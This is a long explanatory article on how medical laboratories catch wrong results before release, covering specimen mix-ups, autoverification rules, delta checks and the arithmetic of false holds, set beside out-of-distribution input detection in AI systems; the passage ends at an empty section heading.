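# Detecting anomalous inputs before an AI system acts: methods from laboratory quality control

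## How a laboratory checks results before releasing them

Medical laboratories measure substances and cells in samples from patients, most often blood, and send the results to the doctors who ordered the tests. Doctors use these results to decide when to prescribe, transfuse and operate. Because some results are wrong, laboratories check them before anyone acts on them, and for decades they have counted how often errors occur and how many the checks miss. Developers of AI systems have a newer version of the same problem, because a trained model will produce an answer for almost any input, even one quite unlike its training data. They want to stop such inputs before the system acts on them.

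In both laboratories and AI systems, a check flags an item that looks suspicious. Holding an item means keeping it back until a person or another program has reviewed it. A false hold is a correct item that the check kept back, and a missed error is a wrong item that passed.

### From the patient's arm to the doctor's screen

The process begins when a doctor orders a test, and even at this step the doctor can pick the wrong patient from the list. A nurse or phlebotomist (a specialist in drawing blood) is then supposed to go to the bedside, confirm the patient's identity with at least two identifiers, draw the blood and label the tube there. *Errors within the total laboratory testing process* (Mrazek, Lippi and colleagues, 2020) cites an observational study in which staff failed to identify the patient as guidelines require in up to 16% of cases. When staff labelled the tube after the draw,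 they did so away from the patient nearly a third of the time.

The worst outcome of such shortcuts is a specimen mix-up, known as "wrong blood in tube", in which one patient's blood is in a tube labelled with another patient's name. SHOT, the British scheme for reporting transfusion hazards, received 992 reports of mix-ups in 2025, more than in any earlier year. All were near misses, meaning that staff noticed them before they caused harm. *Near Miss* (Rosa, Bolton-Maggs and Molloy, 2026) attributes 40% of them mainly to a failure to identify the patient and another 34% to labelling away from the patient. In 336 of the 719 reports that gave both blood groups, the patient could have received incompatible red cells, which can kill.

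A sample from the right patient can also be contaminated or damaged before it reaches the instrument. If staff draw blood from an arm with a running drip, infusion fluid contaminates the sample. Some tubes contain potassium-EDTA, an additive that prevents clotting, and a trace of it in the wrong tube raises the measured potassium and lowers the measured calcium. Rough handling bursts red cells (haemolysis), which releases their contents into the liquid that the instrument measures.

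When a tube arrives, staff first compare its identifiers with those on the request, and cancel the test if the identifiers don't match or the label is missing. An automated optical measurement then shows whether burst cells, bile pigment or fat will interfere with the analysis. The analyser itself can be faulty, so staff regularly run control samples with known values, and should release no results while the control measurements are out of range.

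After the measurement, staff should compare each result with the normal range, the diagnosis and the patient's earlier results, according to the Croatian national recommendations, *Post-analytical laboratory work* (Lenicek Krleza, Honovic and colleagues, 2019). Where a laboratory uses autoverification, software releases the results that pass a set of rules and holds the rest for staff to review. Typical rules are the limit check, which flags a value outside a fixed range, and the delta check, which flags too large a difference from the same patient's previous result. When staff hold a flagged result, they look for clots and burst cells, check the labels, retest the sample and the previous one if they still have it, and may phone the doctor or ask for a new blood sample. If they still doubt the result, they send the report without it and add a comment explaining why.

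After a laboratory releases a result, only the doctor is left to notice an error, and a doctor may receive up to 1,000 results a week. Mrazek and colleagues cite one analysis in which a laboratory corrected 0.01% of its results after reporting them, but documented telling the responsible people in only 58% of those cases.

A later check can catch an error that earlier ones miss, as in a case described in *Right Patient, Wrong Sample* (Astion, 2006). A phlebotomist put another patient's label on blood from a man awaiting knee surgery. The hospital required a nurse or physician to verify the patient's identity and initial the label. Because it was the change of shift, the phlebotomist took the tube to the nurses' station, where a nurse who had not taken part in the identification signed it. The check on arrival also failed, probably because the request form carried the same wrong identifiers.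 A technician found the error only after the measurement, when the other patient's haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, appeared to have changed surprisingly since the day before.

According to Astion, laboratories stop 85% of mislabelled specimens before releasing results, most of them on arrival. In the British reports, by contrast, staff found only 115 of the 992 mix-ups before testing, and 804 during testing or when they authorised the results. The timing probably differs because Astion's figure includes tubes with missing or contradictory labels, which are easy to spot. In a true mix-up, the label may match the paperwork, and staff can then detect the error only by testing the blood.

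Most laboratory errors occur before the instrument measures the sample. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-analytical phase errors constitute the vast majority of errors*, counted 87,317 errors among 37.7 million results at one American laboratory, and 98.4% of the errors arose before analysis. Only 451 arose during the measurement itself. In older studies, the pre-analytical share was 62 to 68%. Differences in what each study counted must explain part of the gap, since haemolysis alone made up 70% of the errors at the American laboratory, but the share was still 94.6% without haemolysis. Mrazek and colleagues attribute the low error rates inside the laboratory to the strict control that trained staff have over the work there. Laboratory staff have much less control over what happens on a ward.

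### One wrong item and drift

A sample mix-up spoils the results of only one or two patients, while a badly calibrated analyser shifts every result slightly, and no single result may look odd. This lasting change in a whole stream of measurements is called drift. A check that is good at detecting drift can be nearly useless for finding a single wrong result, and vice versa.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that patients' potassium values average 4.2 millimoles per litre with a standard deviation of 0.4, and that the analyser starts to read 0.2 too high. A patient at 4.2 now appears at 4.4, which nobody would question. But the average of 1,000 patients normally varies by only about 0.4/√1000, or 0.013. The shift is about sixteen times that, so anyone who watches the average will see it. Now suppose that the analyser is working properly, but one contaminated sample among the thousand reads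 2.0 too high, a dangerous error for that patient. The average rises by only 0.002, so the error can be found only by checking the individual value.

Control samples also miss errors that affect only one patient's sample. A control is not drawn from a patient, so it cannot reveal a wrong label, and it lacks the unusual antibodies in a patient's blood that may interfere with a test. Plebani (2018), in *Analytical quality*, credits statistical quality control with part of a hundredfold fall in measurement errors over a few decades, and judges it effective against systematic errors. Plebani found no system for reporting errors peculiar to a single sample, however, and called their prevalence "highly speculative".

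*Practical application of the patient data-based quality control method* (2024) reports that a daily average of patients' potassium values gave earlier warning of systematic errors than control samples did, but was worse at detecting random errors. The researchers removed outliers before averaging. This helps detect drift, because extreme values hide small shifts, but the discarded values may well include results from contaminated samples.

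### How often a flag is right

Four quantities describe a check on single items. Sensitivity is the share of real errors that it flags. Specificity is the share of correct results that it lets pass. The base rate is the share of all results that are really wrong. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged results that are really wrong, and it follows from the other three:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

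The numerator is the share of all results that are wrong and flagged. The second term in the denominator is the share of all results that are correct but still flagged.

Take an invented check with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, which sounds respectable, and apply it to 100,000 results of which 100 are wrong.

| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| Passed | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
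| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The PPV is 90/5,085, or about 1.8%, so staff would have to review 56 or 57 flagged results for every real error they found. Perfect sensitivity would catch all 100 errors but raise the PPV only to 2.0%. Raising specificity to 99.5% instead would lift it to about 15%, because nearly all the flags come from correct results, which vastly outnumber errors. The usual way to raise specificity is to widen the limits, which lets more errors through. Astion calls this tradeoff inherent in the delta check.

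Whether a PPV of 1.8% is acceptable depends on what a review involves. If it means running the same tube again, 56 reviews may be worth doing to prevent one transfusion of the wrong blood, but they probably aren't if each one means drawing new blood from a sick patient.

The base rate in the example is plausible. Errors affected 0.23% of the results that Lin and colleagues studied, or about 0.07% excluding haemolysis. At those base rates, the invented check would have a PPV of 4.0% or 1.2%. Base rates can differ even more between settings. *Key incidents identified by the Royal College of Pathologists of Australasia* (Jayanetti, Roxby and Badrick, 2025) reports benchmark rates for specimens from the wrong patient, set so that 80% of participating laboratories do no worse. The benchmark is 44.8 per 100,000 requests in emergency departments and 1.6 in community collection. If these were the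 base rates, about 1 flag in 125 from the same check would be correct in emergency departments, and about 1 in 3,500 in community collection.

All such figures deserve some suspicion, because laboratories can count only the errors that somebody found. Jayanetti and colleagues think their wrong-patient figures are probably too low for this reason. *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors* (2025) gives an estimate of 1 mix-up in 1,000 samples and describes that as too low as well. Astion contrasts a published mislabelling rate of about 0.05% with the 0.2 to 0.3% that pathologists typically find in their own hospitals. Undercounting makes the PPV look worse than it is, because the true base rate is higher, and makes sensitivity look better, because errors that nobody finds are not counted as missed.

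### Unfamiliar inputs to AI systems

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike the data a machine-learning model was trained on. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) lists new categories of object, unexpected environmental conditions and corrupted sensor readings as examples. In *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), Hong, Yue and colleagues describe a child's chest X-ray being sent to a model trained only on images of adults. They worry about silent failure, in which the model returns a diagnosis in the usual form with no warning to the doctor. They think a trustworthy model should be able to report that it cannot make a reliable diagnosis and pass the case to a human expert, which is called deferral.

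*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the usual detectors work. A program computes a score for each input and compares it with a threshold. One common score is the highest probability the model assigns to any category, on the theory that this probability will be lower for unfamiliar material. The paper also distinguishes two kinds of change. In the first, the input looks different but the correct category stays the same, as when a model receives a cartoon of a dog instead of a photograph. In the second, the input fits none of the model's categories, so any answer it gives will be wrong, as when a model that can only answer "cat" or "dog" receives a picture of an airplane.

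Input monitoring is the wider practice of checking the inputs a model receives in use, individually or as a stream. The laboratory terms carry over fairly directly. A measurement corresponds to an input, releasing it corresponds to letting the system act, and holding it corresponds to deferral. A mix-up resembles a single bad input, and a miscalibrated analyser resembles a lasting change in the inputs, such as when a hospital replaces its scanner.

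The analogy is imperfect in one way. A blood test measures something that has a true value, and testing a fresh sample will usually give a result close to it. The child's X-ray is already accurate, and the mistake is giving it to that model. For AI systems, "wrong" therefore has to cover both false inputs and accurate ones that the model cannot handle.

### Unusual results and wrong results

Nearly every check described so far flags unusual inputs, so it can flag a correct input that is unusual and miss a wrong input that looks normal.

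Sick people often have unusual blood results, and healthy people sometimes do too. Laboratories commonly define the normal range as the middle 95% of results from a reference population, so 5% of that population falls outside it by definition. Lenicek Krleza and colleagues note that a large change between two of a patient's results may come from a problem with the sample or a real change in the patient. For example, troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, rises steeply in a heart attack. A rule that held every result showing a steep rise would delay results that doctors urgently need.

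Wrong results can look ordinary. Staff discovered 49 of the British mix-ups only after testing, often when a clinician was reading the results. The laboratories had missed them because the blood group matched the intended patient's, or because they had no earlier record of that patient. Mrazek and colleagues describe a similar problem in immunoassays, tests that use antibodies to find a substance. Interfering material in a patient's blood can alter up to 4% of these results, and the altered value may fit the clinical picture.

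AI models show both failures. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) trained a model on handwritten digits and then gave it pictures of clothing. The model was very uncertain about some of the digits, but not about some of the clothes. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, and tested whether a standard method could pick out pictures of dogs as unfamiliar. The method scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier did not distinguish dogs well from cats because its training had never required it to.

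Li and colleagues conclude that detectors built on such classifiers are misconceived and that no simple fix exists. Their logic is convincing, but they may underestimate how useful these detectors can be, because a laboratory's delta check has the same flaw. It measures change, while the laboratory wants to know whose blood is in the tube. Even so, a change in haemoglobin led the technician to the mix-up before the knee operation.

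## Automatic release rules in hospital laboratories

Autoverification, in which software releases results without human review, has advanced furthest in routine blood chemistry. In the core chemistry laboratory at the University of Iowa's academic medical centre, software at first released 40% of results this way. Krasowski, Davis and colleagues (2014) report in *Autoverification in a core clinical chemistry laboratory at an academic medical center* that the share rose to 99.5% over 13 years.

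The first rules were crude and ran in the laboratory's database of orders and results. Most later rules run in middleware, a program between the analysers and that database. In Data Innovations' *Webinar Q&A*, Iowa staff recall that two to four laboratory employees wrote these rules with some help from the vendor, starting cautiously with a few.

A release rate of 99.5% means that few results were held by mistake. It doesn't measure how many errors were released, because software that released everything would have a rate of 100%.

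### The rules in order

A typical system holds any result that fails even one rule. The rules at Iowa cover six kinds of problem.

Instrument error flags are warnings that the analyser sends with a measurement, for example that it detected a clot, drew too little sample or ran short of reagent.

Interference rules use the optical measurement of burst cells (haemolysis), bile pigment and fat. Each test needs its own threshold, because burst cells distort some tests much more than others. Titus (2022) describes the Mayo Clinic's central laboratory, where the software holds the potassium result from a haemolysed sample but releases the other results from the same tube.

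An analyser's measuring range covers the concentrations it can measure reliably. If a sample's concentration is above this range, staff or the analyser must dilute the sample and measure it again. Iowa's lowest release rates were for tests that often needed this step, including tests for the drugs gentamicin, lithium and methotrexate. Staff had to dilute many of these samples and enter the results by hand, so most of the holds were not due to a suspected error.

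Limit checks for absurd values withhold any result that almost no living patient could have. Loh, Tan and colleagues give the example of a potassium above 8 millimoles per litre (mmol/L) in *An Objective Approach to Deriving the Clinical Performance of Autoverification Limits*.

Signs of contamination usually involve two or more tests. For example, high potassium and low calcium suggest contamination with potassium-EDTA. Iowa also has rules for results that contradict each other. Albumin is one of the proteins in blood plasma, so it cannot exceed total protein. When a result showed otherwise, the usual cause was a short sample or an air bubble that the analyser had failed to detect. Another rule compares the chemical measurement of bilirubin, a bile pigment, with the optical one. A large difference usually meant that an abnormal antibody in the patient's blood had interfered with the chemical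 test.

Such contradictions were very rare, but they are much better evidence of an error than an unusual value is. A very sick patient can have almost any albumin level, but not one higher than total protein.

The last kind is the delta check.

A full set of rules can be large. *Combined strategy of knowledge-based rule selection and historical data percentile-based range determination*, a study from Zhongshan Hospital, describes a system that originally had 359 rules for 60 tests. Of these, 120 concerned the measuring range, 107 concerned the instrument's alarms, and only four compared results from different tests. The system in *Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification* had grown to 25,487 rules in six years and made 1.1 million judgements a day.

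### One potassium result

In an invented case, a man on a ward had a potassium of 4.1 mmol/L yesterday. This morning a nurse fills the EDTA tube first, and some of the additive gets into the chemistry tube. The analyser measures a potassium of 6.4 and a calcium of 1.5 (normal is about 2.1 to 2.6).

The analyser sends no warning. The optical check finds 0.2 grams per litre of free haemoglobin from burst cells. Carpenter reports that potassium rises by about 0.3 mmol/L for each gram per litre of free haemoglobin, so burst cells explain only 0.06 of the 2.3 mmol/L increase since the day before, and the interference rule passes the result. A potassium of 6.4 mmol/L also passes the checks for measuring range and absurd values. The contamination rule then holds the result because potassium is high and calcium is low. The delta check would have held it too, because potassium rose so much in a day.

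Suppose much less of the additive got into the tube, and the analyser reports 4.6 for potassium and 2.15 for calcium. Both values are normal and have changed little since yesterday, so the software releases them. For this patient the error is probably harmless. But if the true potassium had been a low 3.2, the same contamination would have raised it to 3.7, which looks normal, and the doctor would not have known to treat the low potassium. A technologist would probably have missed the contamination too. In a real case that Carpenter describes, EDTA contamination was not considered because the calcium was normal.

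### What happens to held results

At one American hospital, staff who suspect contamination first review the patient's results and trends, according to Beaumont Royal Oak's *Automated Chemistry Contaminated Specimen Alert*. They tell the nurse that all samples drawn at that time must be redrawn, and they cancel specimens with obvious EDTA contamination. They still report and document critical results, which may call for urgent treatment. The clinical team can then accept a result as plausible or ask the laboratory to cancel it.

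Waiting for a second sample can be dangerous. *Hemolysis Holdup*, a case on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, describes a patient whose doctor ordered a repeat potassium measurement. The doctor who took over saw mild electrocardiogram changes that high potassium could have caused, but did not start treatment because the repeat result was still pending. It came back at 8.4, and almost immediately the patient went into cardiac arrest and needed resuscitation. A rule that holds values above 8 would have held this result, although it came from a living patient. Staff therefore need to review results held as absurd immediately.

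Laboratories disagree about whether software should release critical results. *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* (Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues, 2025), the Croatian guidance on automatic release, recommends that staff validate every critical result and report it immediately. At Iowa, the software releases a high percentage of critical results and alerts staff, who must still phone the ward and document the call. This gets urgent results to doctors sooner but removes a human check on the results most likely to change treatment. It probably makes sense only where the other rules are good and the laboratory audits its phone calls, as Iowa does.

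The Mayo Clinic holds a result only if a technologist can do something useful about it, such as look for a clot or repeat the test. Its staff found that some of their interference thresholds were needlessly strict. Haemolysis, the bursting of red blood cells, falsely raises the measured level of AST, an enzyme used to detect liver damage. When a patient's AST is already high, the extra amount is a small fraction of the total, so the laboratory could tolerate more haemolysis. Letting the threshold rise with the AST level cut the share of rejected AST samples from 8.1% to 1.5% and spared patients 708 repeat blood draws in about a year. For troponin, the laboratory kept a strict threshold around the values at which doctors decide whether a patient may be having a heart attack.

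### Setting limits from percentiles

Rimac and colleagues list nine ways to set the range for a limit check, such as using the normal range, the limits for critical results, staff consensus or percentiles of past results. Most of these methods give a laboratory no way to estimate how many errors the check will miss.

A laboratory that sets its limits at percentiles of past results can calculate the share of correct results that fall outside them. Loh and colleagues collected about 5,000 past results for each of 12 substances, assumed that all of them were correct, and set the limits at the 5th and 95th percentiles. By construction, 10% of correct results fall outside these limits, so specificity is 90%.

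To find the sensitivity, they added an error to every result and counted how many would now exceed the upper limit. The size of the error was the largest that an Australasian quality programme tolerates for that substance. They first transformed the data to fit a bell curve, so that they could use the formula

sensitivity = P(Z > z), where z = (upper limit − mean of the results with the error) / standard deviation

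Here Z is a random number from the standard bell curve, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

For potassium, the limits were 3.8 and 4.8 mmol/L and the tolerable error was 5%. If results were 5% too high, the upper limit would be 0.94 standard deviations above their mean. P(Z > 0.94) is 17.4%, so the limits would flag about one in six of these results.

Loh and colleagues double this figure because the lower limit catches errors in the other direction, but the figures below are not doubled. A given result is either too high or too low, so the doubled figure is not the chance of catching its error. For chloride, their calculation gives 50% for an upward error of 3% and 100% after doubling, although half of the results with that error would still pass.

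A limit check detects errors better when the substance varies less from person to person. Chloride varies by only 1.3%, so even a small error stands out. The liver enzyme γ-glutamyltransferase varies by 44.5%. Without any error, 5% of its results exceed the upper limit, and an error of 12% raises that share only to 6.1%, so a flagged result is almost no evidence of such an error.

The potassium limits imply a standard deviation of about 0.30 mmol/L. Assuming a normal distribution, we can use the same formula to calculate the sensitivity for wider limits and for an upward gross error of 1.0 mmol/L.

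| Limits (mmol/L) | Specificity | Correct results held per 1,000 | Sensitivity to a 5% error | Sensitivity to an error of 1.0 mmol/L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8–4.8 | 90% | 100 | 17% | 95% |
| 3.7–4.9 | 95% | 50 | 10% | 91% |
| 3.5–5.1 | 99% | 10 | 3% | 76% |
| 3.3–5.3 | 99.9% | 1 | 0.5% | 50% |

Once a laboratory has chosen the specificity, the sensitivity to an error of a given size is fixed. Limit checks detect gross errors reasonably well but small errors poorly.

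A specificity of 90% is also impractical for most hospitals. If a doctor orders eight tests, each with that specificity, and false flags occur independently, only 0.9⁸, or 43%, of correct panels will pass without a flag. Loh and colleagues note that laboratories have often chosen wider limits because they need speed. Their data came from patients in the community. Hospital patients are sicker and their results vary more, so percentiles calculated from hospital data would give wider limits and lower sensitivity.

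Some laboratories reduce false holds by considering the patient's history. In *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays*, Wang, Peng and colleagues describe a Chinese hospital's rules for blood-clotting tests. They initially set the limits at the 5th and 95th percentiles. A result outside the limits can still pass if it is close to the patient's previous result, and patients on anticoagulant drugs have separate limits.

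### Testing the rules against technologists

Laboratories usually compare such rules with the decisions of experienced staff before using them. Nuanin, Tientadakul and colleagues (2020), in *Autoverification Improved Process Efficiency, Reduced Staff Workload, and Enhanced Staff Satisfaction*, did this at a 2,300-bed hospital in Bangkok. Five technologists reviewed 500 past reports, and when fewer than four of them agreed with the software, four pathologists decided by consensus.

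| | Staff would hold | Staff would release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules hold | 8 | 110 | 118 |
| Rules release | 0 | 382 | 382 |
| Total | 8 | 492 | 500 |

The rules held all 8 reports that staff agreed should be held (100% sensitivity) and passed 382 of the other 492 (77.6% specificity). Staff agreed with only 8 of the 118 holds, a positive predictive value of 6.8%. The sensitivity figure is weak evidence because it rests on eight reports. Rules that caught only 70% of such reports would still catch all eight about 6% of the time.

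In five days of data from the same laboratory, 95% of results passed the rules in chemistry, 85% in coagulation, 42% in urine microscopy and 39% in haematology, the counting of blood cells. The haematology rules hold, for example, any first blood count with fewer than 100,000 platelets per microlitre. Such counts are common in a hospital that treats serious illness, so the low pass rate largely reflects how many patients have abnormal blood.

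Nuanin and colleagues also compared the laboratory before and after it adopted the rules. Recorded errors fell from 7 in a month to 1, out of more than 800,000 tests each time. Both counts include only errors that someone reported. The average time to a result fell by less than two minutes, but it rose in the two busiest hours, perhaps because the server was overloaded.

The larger problem is that agreement with technologists is a weak standard of truth. Technologists look at much the same numbers as the software, so if a sample came from the wrong patient but its values are plausible, both will release the result, and the study will count the release as correct. Technologists also review routine results quickly. Nuanin and colleagues timed 13 technologists, who spent an average of seven seconds on each request form, which carried about nine results. *Designing and validating an autoverification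 system of biochemical test results*, a study from a Turkish university laboratory, calls manual verification inherently subjective and not accurate enough.

Staff sometimes catch errors that the rules miss. Of the 13,949 samples in the first month of Wang and colleagues' trial, the software would have released five that two reviewers would have held. All five probably contained small clots that the analyser had not detected. Each value was within its limits, but clotting was slow, or nearly so, and fibrinogen, the protein that forms clots, was low. Wang and colleagues added a rule for this combination. The next month, the reviewers found no missed errors among 14,295 samples, and specificity was 84%. The software then went live and staff stopped reviewing the results it released, so comparing the two could no longer reveal new kinds of missed error.

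Release rules look less accurate when judged by a more independent standard. Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol (2026), in *Optimizing Laboratory Autoverification in Complete Blood Count Testing Using Machine Learning*, judged a Thai hospital's rules partly by manual counts of the different white blood cells. On 12,641 blood counts, the rules held 89% of the results that needed review (sensitivity) and released 46% of those that did not (specificity). Results that needed review made up 31% of the total, and many came from patients whose blood really was abnormal. Manual counts also have errors, because they sample only a few of the cells. Still, a comparison with technologists who had seen only the analyser's numbers might not have revealed the results that the rules missed.

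### A verifier that learns from past reports

A machine-learning model can replace some of these hand-written rules. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) reviews such a system by Zhu and colleagues, who used 6,382 reports with 38 biochemical measurements and the patients' demographic details. The best model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It scored 0.985, where random guessing scores 0.5. Logistic regression scored 0.742. It adds up weighted measurements and so handles combinations of them poorly.

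In a double-blind test in the working laboratory, the system passed 88.14% of reports, with a false-negative rate of 0.62%. The median time to a result fell from 89 to 68 minutes, a much larger reduction than in Bangkok.

Zhu and colleagues' pass rate is lower than Iowa's 99.5%, but they counted whole reports, while Iowa counted single results. If each report contained 20 results and each result had an independent 99.5% chance of passing, about 90% of reports would pass in full. The two systems may therefore hold back a similar amount of work.

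The 0.62% is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on the denominator. If it is a share of all reports, the system wrongly released 62 in every 10,000. If it is a share of the faulty reports, the system caught more than 99% of them. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad want future studies to report false releases and false holds separately, since a false hold wastes time but a false release may harm a patient.

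In the Croatian recommendations, Rimac and colleagues assume hand-written rules, which are easier to test than a random forest. They advise laboratories to enter simulated results just above, just below and exactly at every limit, and to confirm that the software makes the right decision each time. Staff then compare the software's decisions with their own on actual results, examine any results that only the software would release, and review the whole system at least once a year at first. A random forest has no list of limits to test, so a laboratory has to rely much more on the comparison with staff, despite its weaknesses.

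Even simple rules can fail without anyone noticing. A new analyser at the Mayo Clinic sent a message for haemolysis that the middleware was not set up to recognise, so for three tests the software stopped holding results from haemolysed samples. Titus reports that the laboratory learned of this only because an alert technician saw a result that should have been held. Testing with simulated results can miss such a fault, because whoever writes them may use the old message. Running real samples through the whole system would have helped reveal it, but a laboratory cannot practically do that for every combination of rules.

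### Why the rules cannot replace control samples

All these checks assume that the analyser is working properly. Around the start of 2004, the quality-control training company Westgard QC objected that many laboratories had stopped checking this. According to its *Taking Autoverification to the Next Level*, manufacturers reported that laboratories would run control samples in the morning, repeat them until they passed and then release results automatically for the rest of the day. This was legal because American regulations required only two controls every 24 hours.

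The essay argues that rules applied to single patients' results are much less sensitive to instrument errors than control samples are. Figures from Loh and colleagues support this. If an analyser read potassium 5% too high, about 83% of results would still pass even their narrow limits. Westgard QC found that averages of patients' results detect such faults better, but need at least 10 to 20 results and often more than 100.

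The objection applies to rule sets that leave out instrument control, and good ones include it. Rimac and colleagues recommend that software releasing results in real time stop when the controls fail. *Customized middleware experience in a tertiary care hospital hematology laboratory* reports that failed controls were the most common reason for holding results of D-dimer, a test for blood clots, and caused 0.9% of them to be held. Wang and colleagues' system for clotting tests releases nothing if a control has failed or there are no control results from the past 24 hours.

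That requirement only partly addresses Westgard QC's concern. A laboratory could meet it by running one set of controls each morning, and a fault that began at noon could then affect results until the next day. Over six months and 83,699 samples, the software never stopped a sample because of the controls. The analysers may have been very stable, or staff may have repeated failed controls until they passed.

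## Comparing a patient's new result with the last one

A delta check can catch some wrong results that a limit check would pass. A haemoglobin of 140 grams per litre is normal, but if the same patient had 95 yesterday, the blood may well be someone else's.

Laboratories first used delta checks to find such mix-ups. *Use of Delta Checks* (Yenice, 2017) traces the general idea to 1967. In 1974 Nosanchuk and Gottmann compared results by hand to find misidentified samples, and a year later Ladenson described how a computer could do it. The principle has changed little since, according to *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks* (Hong, Cho and colleagues, 2020).

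A rule can express the change in four ways. In the formulas, x₁ is the new result, x₂ the previous one and t the number of days between them. The example uses creatinine, a waste product of muscle that the kidneys remove from the blood.

| Form | Formula | Creatinine rises from 80 to 116 µmol/L in two days |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | x₁ − x₂ | 36 µmol/L |
| Percentage change | 100 × (x₁ − x₂) / x₂ | 45% |
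| Difference per day | (x₁ − x₂) / t | 18 µmol/L per day |
| Percentage change per day | 100 × (x₁ − x₂) / (x₂ × t) | 22.5% per day |

Rimac and colleagues suggest using plain differences for substances that the body keeps within strict limits, such as sodium and potassium, and percentages for enzymes, which can change a great deal. When a result triples, that is a 200% rise, but a return to the original value is only a 67% fall. Hong and colleagues' hospital in Seoul uses limits of +200% and −67% for bilirubin in inpatients, which allow a threefold change in either direction.

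Dividing the change between two results by the time between samples makes sense when the speed of the change matters, as when creatinine rises quickly in acute kidney injury. It works badly for samples taken close together. If sodium rises by a trivial 2 mmol/L in two hours, the rate is 24 mmol/L per day.

### How much change is normal

Even a stable patient's results vary, partly because the measurement is imprecise and partly because the body's chemistry fluctuates. Laboratories express each kind of variation as a standard deviation, given as a percentage of the mean. CVa is the analytical variation, which comes from the measurement, and CVi is the variation within one person.

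Independent variations add as squares, so a single result varies by √(CVa² + CVi²). The difference between two results has twice the variance of one, which adds a factor of √2. Multiplying by z, the chosen number of standard deviations, gives the reference change value (RCV):

RCV = √2 × z × √(CVa² + CVi²)

About 5% of a stable patient's changes exceed the RCV by chance with z = 1.96, and about 1% with z = 2.58. *Moving percentage of failed delta checks* (Yilmaz, Sen and colleagues, 2026) proposes detecting drift by counting changes that exceed the RCV. For creatinine, it gives a CVa of 2.5% and a CVi of 4.7%, which combine to 5.3%. Multiplying this by √2 and 2.58 gives an RCV of 19%, so a stable patient's creatinine could go from 80 to 95 µmol/L without being flagged.

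In hospitals, far more than 1% of changes exceed the RCV. Hong and colleagues applied limits with z = 2.58 to 491,699 pairs of inpatients' results. The limits flagged 8.2% of the creatinine pairs and 35.3% of the glucose pairs, while the hospital's existing rules flagged 2.1% and 2.5%. This is probably because the RCV describes people in a steady state, and hospital patients are ill and receiving treatment.

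Hong and colleagues tried several remedies. Ignoring pairs in which both results were normal cut the flags for cholesterol from 13.2% to 2.3%, but this rule cannot detect a mix-up between two people with normal results. They also multiplied the RCV by twice the upper limit of the normal range to get a fixed difference. This brought the flags below 2% for every test they tried except glucose, but only because the limits became very wide. For sodium, the calculation gives 12.8 mmol/L, while the hospital's existing limits for inpatients were a rise of 7 or a fall of 8. The researchers counted flags, not errors, so we can't tell from their results how many errors the wider limits would miss.

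A laboratory can also set limits from the changes it sees in its own patients. *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory* (Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro, 2021) uses the 5th and 95th percentiles of inpatients' changes at a hospital in Barcelona. For creatinine, the limits were a fall of 25% and a rise of 40%. Limits set this way allow for illness and treatment, but they flag 10% of results by design.

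### Why creatinine reveals a mix-up and sodium mostly does not

When staff mix up two samples, the apparent change is a difference between two people. It will stand out only if people differ from one another more than each person varies from day to day. The index of individuality compares these two kinds of variation as CVi / CVg, where CVi is the variation within one person and CVg is the variation between different people's average levels. A fuller version, √(CVa² + CVi²) / CVg, includes the imprecision of the measurement, CVa.

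According to *Relationship between biological variation and delta check rules performance* (2020), the specificity of a delta check depends mainly on within-person variation (CVi), and its sensitivity on between-person variation (CVg). Specificity depends on how widely the changes between correct results are spread. If we ignore measurement error and assume normal distributions, these changes have a standard deviation of √2 × CVi. Sensitivity depends on the spread of changes after a mix-up, when the standard deviation is √2 × √(CVi² + CVg²).

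Rimac and colleagues give a CVi of 4.4% and a CVg of 16.2% for creatinine, so changes after a mix-up are typically 3.8 times as large as ordinary ones. A limit that flags 1% of correct pairs is 2.58 standard deviations of ordinary changes. That equals only 0.68 standard deviations (2.58/3.8) of the changes caused by mix-ups, so the limit would catch about half of all mix-ups. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for three other tests. Mean corpuscular volume (MCV) is the average size of the red blood cells.

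| Test | CVi | CVg | Index | Mix-ups flagged at 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCV | 0.8% | 3.9% | 0.21 | 60% |
| Creatinine | 4.4% | 16.2% | 0.27 | 50% |
| Sodium | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.71 | 13% |
| Potassium | 3.9% | 5.3% | 0.74 | 13% |

The body regulates sodium tightly, so levels usually differ little between patients. Creatinine levels vary more because they depend on muscle mass and kidney function, which differ widely between people.

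Rimac and colleagues recommend delta checks for frequently ordered tests with a low index of individuality, generally below 0.6. The threshold comes from a separate debate about how useful a population's normal range is for an individual. *The index of individuality is often a misinterpreted quantity characteristic* (1999) explains that Harris introduced the index in 1974 and that others have used it to judge this.

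The index can be uncertain. Jonker, Aslan and colleagues (2020), in *Critical appraisal and meta-analysis of biological variation estimates for kidney related analytes*, pooled seven studies of sodium and obtained a CVi of 0.5% and a CVg of 1.2%, which give an index of 0.42. That would make sodium a good candidate for comparison with the patient's last result. But the confidence intervals run from 0.2 to 1.4% for CVi and from 0.5 to 1.4% for CVg, so the true index could easily be above 0.6. Measurement error also raises the index. The fuller version, which includes it, is 0.97 with the imprecision of 1.05% that Hong and colleagues calculated for their analysers.

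### Swapped results in Calgary

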